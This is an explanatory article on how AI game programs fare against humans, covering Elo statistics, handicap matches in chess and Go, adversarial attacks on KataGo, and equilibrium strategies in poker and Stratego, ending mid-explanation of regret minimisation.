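# How Well Current AI Systems Do in Adversarial Contests Against Humans

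## What it means for a machine to beat a person

Contests between people and computers are among the oldest tests in artificial intelligence (AI). *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) traces them back to Turochamp, a chess program that Alan Turing and David Champernowne wrote in 1948. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Researchers have also set machines against people in poker, video games, table tennis, drone racing, air combat, programming, persuasion and computer intrusion.

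Developers often describe the winning systems as superhuman. Used carefully, the word means that a system reliably beats the best human players under stated conditions, though it may still lose sometimes and people may find ways to beat it. The conditions matter as much as the score, because a match against a machine can differ from the contest people normally play in its rules, time limits or the information each side receives.

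### Opposition, races and influence

In direct opposition, each side acts against the other. A Go player takes territory the opponent wanted, a fencer parries, and an intruder in a defended network faces staff trying to shut him out. A system that plays well on average can still lose to an opponent who finds a situation it handles badly and steers the game there.

A race sets everyone the same task and compares the results. Programming contests mostly work this way, with organisers ranking entrants by which problems they solve and how quickly. Entrants can do little or nothing to interfere with one another, so a machine loses points for a weakness only if the problems happen to expose it. Finishing first shows that a program was fast and accurate on those problems, but not how it would cope with an opponent who studies it.

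In a contest of influence, the aim is to change what a person believes or does. That person may be the opponent, as in a negotiation, or a third party, such as the audience of a debate. The machine then has to predict people, who often depart from what game theory prescribes. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) uses the Ultimatum game as an example. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The optimal reply is to accept any positive offer, but people also care about fairness and pride. A machine that practised bargaining only against copies of itself could therefore learn a style that fails with humans.

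### Basic terms

A contest is zero-sum when one side's gain equals the other's loss. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent to play a browser war game using only the final result, scored +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Persuasion need not be zero-sum, because a listener may benefit from changing her mind.

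The Generals.io agent learned through self-play, improving by playing against copies of itself. It started from random settings and had no human games to imitate.

Hidden information is the part of a game's state that a player cannot see. In Stratego, a board wargame, each player arranges 40 pieces in secret. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of possible arrangements above 10^33, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em poker. Hidden information also forces a strong player to randomise, because an opponent could learn and exploit a fixed pattern.

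Search means working out possible continuations before choosing a move. Zhang and Sandholm's program Obscuro plays Fog of War chess, a variant in which players see only their own pieces and the squares to which those pieces can move. On each turn, Obscuro samples at most a few hundred of the positions that fit its observations, calculates how both sides might play on from them, and extends this calculation until its time runs out. Doubling the time per move improves its play, but by less when the time is already long. A version with an eighth of a second per move scored 56.4% against one with a sixteenth, while a version with 16 seconds scored 52.3% against one with 8.

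A narrow AI system is built and trained for one game or task and cannot take on another without new training. KataGo, a leading Go program, cannot play chess. Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) observe in *Leveling the Playing Field* that people expect the best Go player in the world to be at least passable at a similar game, and that most game-playing programs fall short of this expectation. A general-purpose model, usually a large language model, learns from broad data and can do many tasks without being rebuilt for each. The same model can write a program, argue a case and attempt a game of chess.

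A handicap gives the weaker side an advantage at the start. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone handicap, worth roughly 18 points according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*.

Exploitability is how much a strategy would lose, on average, to the opponent best suited to beat it. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays rock breaks even against a random opponent and loses every round to someone who always plays paper.

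### Ratings

Many games express playing strength as an Elo rating, a number that goes up with wins and down with losses. Only the difference between two ratings carries meaning. If one player stands d points above another, the formula for the stronger player's expected score is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal players have d = 0 and an expected score of 0.5. At a gap of 400 points the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. At 800 points it gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. *Learning to Play* (2026) places a chess beginner at around 800, a mid-level player at around 1600 and a professional at around 2400. On those figures the beginner should take about one point in a hundred games from the mid-level player, who should do equally badly against the professional.

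The formula can also convert a score into a rating lead. Obscuro won 16 games and lost 4 against the top-ranked Fog of War player, and that 80% score corresponds to a lead of 241 points.

Ratings are comparable only within the pool of players that produced them, so a 2400 on one website and a 2400 on another are not the same strength. They also rest on the assumption that if A tends to beat B, and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan prove in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) that when this assumption fails, the estimated ratings depend on who plays whom. A program could therefore top a ladder and still have a losing record against an unusual opponent it seldom meets.

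### How many games are enough

If two equally strong players play five games with no draws, each has a 50% chance of winning at least three, so a 3–2 victory is almost no evidence of who is stronger. Each player even has a 1 in 32 chance of winning all five games by luck.

Straka and colleagues' agent won 189 games and lost 67, a win rate of 73.8%, against the player whom the Generals.io community regards as its best ever. The standard error of a win rate p over n games is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, here about 2.7 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 5 points. An equally matched player would win 128 of 256 games on average, with a standard deviation of 8, so 189 wins is more than seven standard deviations above chance. The agent's 32–18 record against another top human is much weaker evidence, since an equally matched player would do at least that well about 3%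 of the time.

Detecting a small advantage takes far more games than detecting a large one. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so halving it takes four times as many. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), a study of programs for the card game Legends of Code and Magic, reports a margin of about 3 points even after 1,000 games. The study sensibly fixed the number of games in advance, since stopping when the score looks good can make an even contest look like a win.

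This arithmetic assumes that games are independent and the odds stay fixed, but people tire, experiment and learn. Sokota and colleagues spread their 20-game Stratego match over three weeks partly so that the human champion could look for weaknesses in a program that would not adapt to him, and they warn that the results were far from independent. A long series therefore reduces the effect of luck and gives the person a chance to find a weakness. If a human loses the first ten games and wins the last five, the order matters more than the total because the person may have found one.

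### Strong play, perfect play and robust play

A system can be better than the average player and still lose to the best. Straka and Schmid's earlier Generals.io agent, described in *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025), reached the top 25 of the human ladder but won only about 10% of its games against the top five. Obscuro beat both groups it faced, winning 97 of 100 completed games against players of mixed ability and 80% of its 20 games against the best.

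Perfect play is a different standard, which requires choosing an optimal move from every legal position. In most serious games nobody can check for it because nobody knows the optimal moves. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, chose two games in which an exact solver can identify them. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and try to line up four. In Chomp, they take turns removing a square along with all the squares below it and to its right, and whoever takes the top-left corner loses. Kong and colleagues trained agents with the method of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go through self-play and search. They recorded 60 full games of self-play for each set-up and compared the moves with the solver's.

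In Connect Four the agents matched the solver on 78.5% of moves, but every one of the 60 games contained a mistake, the first coming on average around the second move. On Chomp boards of 9×10 and 10×11 squares the match rate fell to 60.9% and 47.4%, and again every game contained a mistake. Self-play may be part of the cause. In 117 of 814 Connect Four positions that the solver rated as lost for the player to move, that player went on to win because the opposing copy failed to exploit its advantage. An agent trained on such results will overrate bad positions.

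Kong and colleagues then added guidance from the solver during training. The Chomp agent played all 60 games on the 10×11 board without a mistake, but it chose a wrong move in 6 of 35 positions generated by random moves. In Connect Four, the guidance raised the match rate to 84.9%, but the agent still played no perfect games. None of these agents played people, so the study doesn't show whether they were superhuman. It does show that the AlphaZero method can produce a capable player that is well short of perfect, in games small enough for a solver to check.

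In games of hidden information, even a perfect player loses some games, because chance and bluffing decide part of the outcome. A player is perfect if no opponent can gain an edge over it on average, which is called having zero exploitability. Poker programs of the mid-2010s were far from perfect, even when they nearly tied with one another. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, note that fewer than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand separated the top three programs in that year's competition (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand). They then built a simple counter-strategy that had access to its opponent's betting probabilities and looked only one action ahead. It won several big blinds per hand from the competition programs they tested, whereas a player who folded every hand at once would have lost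 only about three quarters of a big blind per hand.

Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly in large games. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) explains that researchers instead use substitutes, including whether human professionals can beat the program. In such a match, a person with limited time searches for weaknesses, and a machine's victory shows that this person did not find one that was good enough. A more determined search can still find one. The Legends of Code and Magic study found that agents closely matched head to head were 28 points apart against an opponent trained specifically to beat them, although it ran that test only once per defence. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that one of its authors, a Go expert, learned an attack that a computer had discovered and used it to beat KataGo at a setting that top professionals normally cannot beat.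 This did not require being better than those professionals at ordinary Go.

### What to check in a match report

Canaan and colleagues argue that a completely fair contest between a person and a machine is impossible, since the machine would have to share a human's body, upbringing and nerves. They list several ways in which the two sides can differ, including what each perceives, how it acts, how much it has practised and how much computing power it uses. Whether such a difference spoils the result depends on the question. Inhuman reaction speed makes a video game a poor test of strategy, but Canaan and colleagues point out that the same speed could be very useful in real-world work. A reader can usually recover the following conditions from a match report:

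- The opponent's level. "Human players" may mean volunteers, strong amateurs or a world champion, and the opponent's rank within the game says more than the title "expert".
- Changes to the rules. OpenAI's program for the team video game Dota 2 played with a reduced choice of characters, which removed situations that human teams normally have to prepare for. Handicaps belong here too.
- Sensors, speed and thinking time. The Dota 2 program received the health of every visible unit as data, while a human has to click on units one by one. Clocks can also favour the person. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report from a Guangzhou newspaper, gives Shin five hours per game plus 30 seconds a move, against 20 seconds a move for KataGo, which also had to stop calculating while he thought.
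- The number of games. Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov was 3½–2½ over six games, a margin that two equal players could easily produce.
- Preparation on each side. Kasparov complained that he had not seen Deep Blue's earlier games, while IBM's team had prepared openings with him in mind, though none of that special preparation came up in the match. Obscuro's opponent had one night to study the first ten games. Shin spent months studying KataGo, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), and still said he could not be confident of beating it consistently with two stones.

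## Chess and Go: even games, handicap games and exploited weaknesses

Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov was the first time a program had beaten a top player in a full match at classical time limits, the slow pace of serious tournaments, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). (Leela Chess Zero is a volunteer project that builds an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero.) Go took almost two decades longer. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) traces the progress of Go programs from hand-written rules to Crazy Stone, which marked the arrival of Monte Carlo tree search around 2006. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, sooner than specialists had predicted in 2014. A year later it beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie 3–0 (also reported in 羊城晚报).

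Games without a handicap soon became one-sided in AI's favor. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that ELF OpenGo, an open-source Go program, won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. In chess, grandmaster Andrew Tang scored 4 points out of 44, with one win and six draws, against an early version of Leela running on a single consumer graphics card (Lichess, *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero*). Shin Jin-seo said before his two-stone match with KataGo in July 2026 that nobody can currently beat AI in an even game (International Business Times, *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*).

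A handicap large enough to make the result uncertain gives more information about the gap between chess programs and humans than ratings or games on equal terms do. Lichess' *Leela Chess Zero vs Stockfish* gives Stockfish, the other leading chess program, a rating of 3639 and Leela 3623 in Season 21 of the Top Chess Engine Championship, some years ago. Under the Elo formula, that 16-point difference means an expected score of about 52% for Stockfish. Both ratings come from games between programs, so they are not comparable with a human champion's rating. Games on equal terms don't measure the gap well either, because a machine that wins nearly every game could be 600 points stronger or 1,200.

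### How a network and a tree search choose a move

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. Its network takes a position and produces two main outputs. The policy gives each legal move a probability of being the right choice, and the value estimates the chance of winning from that position. (AlphaGo used separate networks for the two jobs.) The search then builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time:

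1. Starting from the position on the board, the program follows moves already in the tree. At each position, it takes the move with the highest selection score.
2. On reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it and runs the network on it to get a policy and a value.
3. It carries the new value back along the path and updates the average for every move on the way, switching between the two players' points of view.
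4. It repeats these steps until it runs out of time, then normally plays the move it has visited most often.

The selection score of a move is

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average value of the continuations examined after that move, P is the probability from the policy, N is the number of visits to the current position, and n is the number of those visits that chose this move. The constant c sets how much the program explores. The second part of the formula is a bonus for promising moves that the program has rarely tried, and it shrinks as n grows.

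Suppose c is 1 and the program has visited the current position 100 times, so √N is 10. Move A has Q = 0.55, P = 0.60 and 79 visits. Move B has Q = 0.50, P = 0.30 and 19 visits. The other two visits were to other moves.

- Move A scores 0.55 + 0.60 × 10 / 80 = 0.625.
- Move B scores 0.50 + 0.30 × 10 / 20 = 0.650.

The next visit therefore goes to B, even though A has the better average. If that visit ends in a position with a value of 0.10, B's average drops to 0.48 and its score to about 0.624, which puts A slightly ahead, so A gets the following visit. If the position has a value of 0.90 instead, B's score rises to about 0.664 and the program keeps examining it. The search spends most of its time on the moves the policy rates highest, but it can still choose a different one.

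KataGo's training uses the same search. After each game KataGo plays against itself, the training software adjusts the policy to match the moves the search preferred and the value to match who won. A better network improves the next search, which produces better training examples. KataGo also learns to predict which player will own each point of the board, which speeds up its training. *Adversarial Policies* estimates that training the version it studied would take a single V100, a data-centre graphics processor, more than 15,000 days. Stockfish uses a much smaller network than KataGo and examines far more positions, discarding lines that it can prove are no better than one it has already found.

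Researchers measure search in visits per move. *Adversarial Policies* estimates that at 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. It is competitive with top professionals even without search, when it plays the policy's first choice.

### Two stones: Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In a two-stone game, Black has two stones on the board before White moves. Shin took Black against KataGo in all three games of the July 2026 series. Go programs estimated his starting lead at 18.5 points and his chance of winning at 99%. Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* reports that Shin told reporters he had picked two stones because he expected three to give him the advantage.

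Shin lost the first game on July 17. He planned to avoid fighting and protect his lead, but KataGo's second move was an approach from an unusual distance. Shin thought the move lost about a point, yet it made a month of preparation useless. At move 103 he tried to split two groups of White stones, and the estimated odds turned against him for the first time. KataGo then captured five stones in the lower right. Shin resigned after 245 moves, about 29 points behind, with almost two hours left on his clock.

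In the second game, on July 19, Shin steered the opening into a long sequence that professionals have studied since AlphaGo popularised it. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that the players completed 53 moves in about five minutes and settled roughly a quarter of the board, leaving KataGo less room for complications. At move 102, Shin abandoned his policy of avoiding fights and cut a large White group in two. He told Korea JoongAng Daily that he would not have risked the cut if he had been short of time. His estimated chance of winning dipped to 89% during the fighting that followed, but he won by 4.5 points after nearly five hours.

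The third game, on July 21, was the calmest. KataGo changed its opening and Shin concentrated on territory. His estimated chance of winning never fell below 95%, and he won by 11.5 points after 221 moves.

The 99% figure may not reflect a human's chances, since Shin lost one of his three games from that starting point. Programs such as KataGo learn their estimates from self-play, so the figure means that a program with an 18.5-point lead would almost always beat a copy of itself. A person has to protect the lead for more than a hundred moves against an opponent that rarely errs. Shin had never beaten a similarly strong program in practice with a two-stone handicap, according to International Business Times. KataGo also had an overwhelming record in earlier two-stone games against professionals, according to the South Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo, as cited in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) by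 the Chinese news site 观察者网.

Three games are also too few to show whether two stones make a fair match. A player with only a 30% chance of winning each game would win at least two out of three about 22% of the time. Shin told The Korea Times that the result did not compare with Lee's single win over AlphaGo in an even game, and he declined to suggest a different handicap for a rematch. Before the match, some analysts had thought that a human might need six stones. The series makes that look too pessimistic for the world's best player with five hours to think.

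The 20-second limit did little to handicap KataGo. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that it could consider 26,000 variations in that time. If a variation corresponds roughly to a visit, that is over six times the amount of search at which *Adversarial Policies* describes KataGo as clearly superhuman.

Human players have also improved by studying with these programs. Park Jung-sang, a professional who commentated on the match, told The Korea Times that without the past ten years of learning from AI, even three stones would have been difficult. Cerioli and colleagues found a related change in professional games from 1980 to 2026. They measured how much the fate of each group of stones depended on the rest of the board. This interdependence started rising around 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled at a higher level than before the rise. The measure relies on KataGo's evaluations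 of each position and does not track playing strength, but it suggests that professionals now accept more complicated positions than they used to. They still handle these positions less well than programs do. In balanced positions, human error rates climb through the late middle game, while the programs' error rates seem to stay low.

### Missing pieces: Leela against grandmasters

Shin thought KataGo's weakness when behind was that it did not take desperate risks. Chess developers have spent several years removing that weakness from Leela. In an odds game, the program starts without one of its pieces, and the strongest move against a perfect opponent is often a poor choice against a person. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares this to rock-paper-scissors, where choosing at random is safe but does not exploit an opponent's habits.

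The developers first used Leela's normal network with a setting called contempt, which makes the program assume that its opponent is weaker, and then trained a specialised network. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes the training games, in which the contempt version played without a knight against a program that imitated strong human play. The new network could therefore learn which bad positions a strong human tends to mishandle. It also tends to avoid exchanging pieces, because a fixed deficit matters more when fewer pieces remain. For example, being behind by 9 units of material to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4.

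The scores of the matches with David Navara and Awonder Liang come from Leela Chess Zero, and the score of an unofficial match with Aleksandr Lenderman comes from Marcogio9. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) is a forum thread in which Blass and Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds programs on his home computers, discuss the games with Benjamin and Fabiano Caruana. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports the matches with Hikaru Nakamura. In the table, "3 min + 2 s" means each player has three minutes for the game plus two seconds for each move.

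| Grandmaster | Date | Leela's missing piece | Time limit | Score (Leela–human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara | March 2024 | Knight | Mixed, mostly 3 min + 2 s | 3–7 |
| Aleksandr Lenderman | Autumn 2024 | Knight | 15 min + 10 s | 15–3 |
| Awonder Liang | December 2024 | Knight | Mixed, mostly 3 min + 2 s | 9.5–4.5 |
| Joel Benjamin | January 2025 | Knight | 60 min + 30 s | 3.5–4.5 |
| Fabiano Caruana | January 2025 | Knight | 3 min + 2 s | 8.5–0.5 |
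| Hikaru Nakamura | 2025 | Knight | Blitz | 14–2 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Mid-2025 | Rook | 3 min + 2 s | 9.5–4.5 |

Navara played the older network and won comfortably. Nine months later Liang, whose rating was almost identical, lost to the specialised network. This is an informal comparison between different players over only 10 and 14 games, but the difference in results is large. Caruana was the world's number two at the time. Nakamura even had the first move in eight of his fourteen rook-odds games. He also drew a match at one minute a side in which Leela played without a queen.

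Benjamin is the exception, and he had by far the most time. His match was the first knight-odds exhibition with a classical time limit. He won the first two games, lost one and drew the other five. Leela took about a second per move, and after the first day Kaufman raised its search limit from 20,000 positions per move to 30,000. Leela scored better after that, though Kaufman acknowledged this might be a coincidence.

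*Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) reports a larger test of how much extra time helps the human side. In November 2025, club players and masters with an average rating of 2166 played 31 games against Leela, which started without a rook. Each side had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, a score of 71%. Under the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a lead of about 155 points, so Leela performed like a player rated 2321. With the same handicap at 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move, it had scored about 75% in 59 games against grandmasters from the world's top 50, a performance rating of 2909. Leela played at blitz speed in Jerusalem too, so only the humans used the extra time. The drop of nearly 600 points is a rough estimate of how much it helped them, because the two groups were very different and many of the Jerusalem players were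 improving juniors with outdated ratings.

Nobody in Jerusalem beat Leela at rook odds with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with 90% to 92%. Leela gradually reduces its deficit until one serious mistake by its opponent makes the game close. The project estimates that a fair classical match would need an opponent rated about 2400 at rook odds and about 2600, a strong grandmaster, at knight odds.

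In early 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to beat Leela over 30 consecutive games within 16 hours, with Leela giving up its queen in exchange for one of the opponent's knights. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong players, mostly at three minutes a side. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed before Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is above 2700, won 20–14. Xiong had lost more games than he won on his first day, and he credited earlier practice against Leela's queen-odds version. The next best score was 25–32. The extra second made such a difference because players needed more than 70 moves on average to beat Leela.

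Almost all these results come from people who work on the program or follow it closely, and most of the games were fast and informal. Leela's style also leads to some avoidable draws. Pablo Ignacio Restrepo, an amateur with a Lichess rating of 2082, drew 5 of 14 fast games at rook odds. In several of them he blocked the position and moved his king back and forth until the moves repeated. He lost the rest of the match heavily, but drawing at rook odds against a program that beats Nakamura is a good result for a player of his level.

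### A weak player that beats KataGo

Handicap games show how far ahead a program is of people who play well. *Adversarial Policies* instead tested whether a program could learn to beat KataGo without being good at Go. The paper treated KataGo as a fixed target. The attacking program could run KataGo's network on any position but could not inspect the network's internal settings. During games it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

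The attacker started with random network weights and trained much as KataGo had, with two main changes. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, and it learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. Its tree search also used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained attacker would lose every game to a strong KataGo and learn slowly, so the researchers first matched it against early, weak versions. Whenever the attacker's win rate passed a threshold, they moved it to a stronger version or gave KataGo more search.

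The first successful attacker exploited the way Go games end. A game ends when both players pass. Under the scoring rules used for computer Go, a player's territory doesn't count if it contains enemy stones, even ones that could never survive. The attacker left such stones around the board. KataGo passed as though it had won, the attacker passed too, and KataGo lost on the count. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo used no search. The researchers then added a simple rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all its next 1,000 games.

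They repeated the training against this corrected KataGo. Training the new attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it found a weakness in ordinary play. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search and 1,007 of 1,052 (95.7%) when KataGo used 4,096 visits a move. Against the original KataGo, which lacked the passing rule, it won 97.3% at the same setting. More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 82% of 50 games at a million visits a move and 72% of 50 at ten million, which takes over an hour a move on good home hardware.

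The attacker beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, even though KataGo beats professionals and professionals beat amateurs. Elo ratings cannot represent this kind of cycle.

In Go, a player captures connected stones of one colour together by filling every empty point next to them. The attacker lets KataGo form a ring of connected stones around a small group of the attacker's own, then surrounds the ring from outside and fills the remaining empty points next to it until it can capture the whole ring. People see the danger easily, but KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. That estimate often collapses only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the ring.

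Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert who learned the attack, is an amateur and worked from the attacker's game records without a computer's help. On a public Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program that the team had no connection with. He won even after giving it nine stones, a head start with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits a move. Other people have since used the method against several more Go programs. Pelrine had understood the idea behind the attack, and his version carried over to new opponents much better than the original attacker's. The original attacker had learned to predict KataGo's replies in particular, and it won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

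Researchers only partly understand why KataGo misjudges these rings. The paper compared KataGo's internal activity on pairs of positions that differed by one stone, only one of which contained a complete ring. The activity was similar up to the network's 25th layer, but at layer 26 a few channels responded very differently. Training KataGo against the attack changed the same channels. These results show where the fault is, but not how it arose. Search has trouble correcting the misjudgment because every visit that stops short of the capture returns the same mistaken value, which keeps the average high. The selection formula can add to the problem by giving too small a bonus to defensive moves that the policy rates as unlikely. With c at 1, a move with a policy probability of one in a thousand has a bonus of only 0.1 after 10,000 visits.

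### Attempts to repair the fault

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions in which the attack was already under way. The original attacker won none of its 50 games against a version from May 2023, even though that version used only 32 visits. The researchers then trained the attacker about 50% more, and it won 47% of its games against the same version at 4,096 visits. It still captured rings, but in a slightly different way.

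In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) looked for a lasting defence by training new attackers against three kinds of defended program.

Tseng and colleagues first tested a later version of Wu's approach, with more ring positions added to the training. A retrained attacker won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. Another attacker used a new method, getting KataGo to give away two stones for nothing when the rule against repeating a position would stop it from recapturing. That attacker won 91% of its games at 512 visits, but did much less well when KataGo searched more. In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks to the training. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker against the May 2024 network, and it won 56% of its games at 65,536 visits by capturing larger rings.

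They also ran their own arms race of nine rounds, each time training a defender against the latest attacker and then an attacker against the new defender. Each defender learned to beat the attackers it had trained against, usually losing only a few games in a hundred. But the ninth attacker still won 42% of its games against the ninth defender at 65,536 visits. A new attacker from outside the arms race won 81% at 512 visits, and training it took less than 5% of the computing power used for the defender.

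Finally, Tseng and colleagues tried a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbouring areas and so might plausibly miss a shape as large as a ring. They trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached professional strength but also lost to ring attacks. They therefore mainly suspect self-play. When KataGo plays itself, its opponent shares its misjudgement and rarely tries to capture a ring, so the training games contain few examples that would correct the error.

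The defences made attacks require more resources and succeed less reliably, particularly when the defender used a lot of search. But KataGo had to learn to stop each variant of the ring attack separately, whereas people find them all about equally easy to stop. The May 2024 network is the latest that Tseng and colleagues attacked, and no later repair appears to have faced the same kind of test, so it is unclear whether the KataGo that Shin played in 2026 still had the weakness. Newspapers reported that he won his two games by settling the opening early, cutting through the centre and protecting his territory carefully.

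### Would a real opponent find it?

One objection is that these attacks are contrived. The researchers had unlimited access to a copy of KataGo that never changed, and they used thousands of processor-days to search for a flaw. Go players had used KataGo intensively since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, no one had exploited this flaw. A human champion who lost a ring of stones in one game would watch for rings in the next. On this view, the experiments show that any fixed program has a losing line, which was already known because perfect play in Go is infeasible.

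A real adversary looks for such flaws, and anyone can download KataGo and practise against it in private for as long as they like. KataGo's years of popularity are weak evidence that such flaws are hard to find, because its users were mostly trying to learn good Go from it, and good Go doesn't lead to the ring attack. An attacker also doesn't need a copy of the exact program he wants to beat, since Pelrine had no access to the internals of the one he defeated on the public server.

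The objection is strong against the passing attack, which depended on an unusual scoring rule and stopped working after one correction. It is much weaker against the ring attack, which uses legal moves in ordinary play, works when people carry it out by hand, and survived a year and a half of attempts to train it away. KataGo may also be unusually vulnerable, as *Adversarial Policies* acknowledges, but separate research, *Approximate exploitability*, reports an attacker that won 65% of its games against a copy of AlphaZero at 800 visits.

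A moderately skilled Go player can exploit the weakness to win most games against KataGo if they can practise against a copy first and the system doesn't change between games. Someone who plays it only once, without preparation, will almost certainly lose.

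## Poker and Stratego: winning with hidden information

Both players in Go see the whole board, so a program can judge a position without knowing how the players reached it. In poker, the chance that an opponent holds an ace depends on how that opponent plays aces. The tree search behind KataGo doesn't work when information is hidden in this way. It took until 2017 for programs to beat leading professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players may bet any amount up to all their chips, and until 2025 for programs to beat the best Stratego players.

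### Why looking ahead fails

In the paper that introduced the poker program Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm (2019) use a version of rock-paper-scissors to explain the problem. One player makes her choice in secret, and then the other makes his. Suppose she searches one move ahead and assumes that he will play each option a third of the time. Each of her options then wins, loses and draws equally often, so all three have a value of zero. By this calculation, playing rock every time is as good as any other strategy. But if he notices that she always plays rock, he will switch to paper, and rock will then be worth −1.

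A search that gives each future position one fixed value can recommend a disastrous strategy in rock-paper-scissors, because the value of playing rock depends on how often a player plays it. Chess doesn't have this problem, because a position has the same value however often a player would choose to enter it.

Players can avoid being exploited by choosing at random in the right proportions. A set of strategies, one for each player, is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only his own. In a two-player zero-sum game, someone who plays an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does, as long as the rules favour neither side or the players alternate seats. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each move at random a third of the time, which also never wins on average. In poker, opponents can go wrong in many more ways, and a player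 using an equilibrium strategy gains from many of their mistakes without having to identify them.

### How often to bluff

Suppose the pot holds $100 and only one player can still bet. Her hand is equally likely to win or lose against her opponent's, and only she knows which. She can check, in which case the players compare hands, or bet $100. If she bets, her opponent can call by putting in $100 of his own, or fold and give up the pot. She should always bet her winning hands, but she has to decide how often to bet her losing ones.

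Let b be the share of her bets that are bluffs. By calling, her opponent risks $100 to win $200, the pot plus her bet. His average gain from a call is

b × 200 − (1 − b) × 100 = 300b − 100

Folding gains him nothing, so he is indifferent between calling and folding when 300b = 100, which gives b = 1/3. If more than a third of her bets are bluffs, he profits by calling every time. If fewer are, he should always fold, and her winning hands earn only the pot. At b = 1/3 she makes one bluff for every two bets with a winning hand, so she bets half of her losing hands and checks the rest.

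Now let c be how often he calls. A bluff wins the $100 pot when he folds and costs her $100 when he calls, so its average gain is

(1 − c) × 100 − c × 100 = 100 − 200c

This is zero when c = 1/2. She should bluff with every losing hand if he calls less than half the time, and never bluff if he calls more often.

At these frequencies, her losing hands earn nothing on average, whether she bluffs or checks. Her winning hands earn $100 when he folds and $200 when he calls, or $150 on average, so she averages $75 across all her hands. If she never bluffed and he knew it, he would fold to every bet and she would average only $50. Bluffing gives him a reason to call, which raises what she earns from her winning hands.

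Real hold'em has four betting rounds, many possible bet sizes and hands whose strength changes as new cards appear. The right frequency at one decision depends on the frequencies at all the others, so a computer has to find them together.

### Regret minimisation

According to Brown and Sandholm, every competitive Texas hold'em program of the six years before Pluribus used some form of counterfactual regret minimisation. In the version behind Pluribus, a program plays against itself as follows:

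1. It starts with a strategy that chooses at random.
2. It deals a hand and plays it out, using the current strategy for every player.
3. It goes back over one player's decisions. Since it knows everyone's strategy, it can work out what each alternative action would have earned.
4. It subtracts what the player's current strategy earned and adds the difference to a running total for that action. This total is the action's regret.
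5. It changes the player's strategy so that actions with more regret come up more often, then deals another hand.

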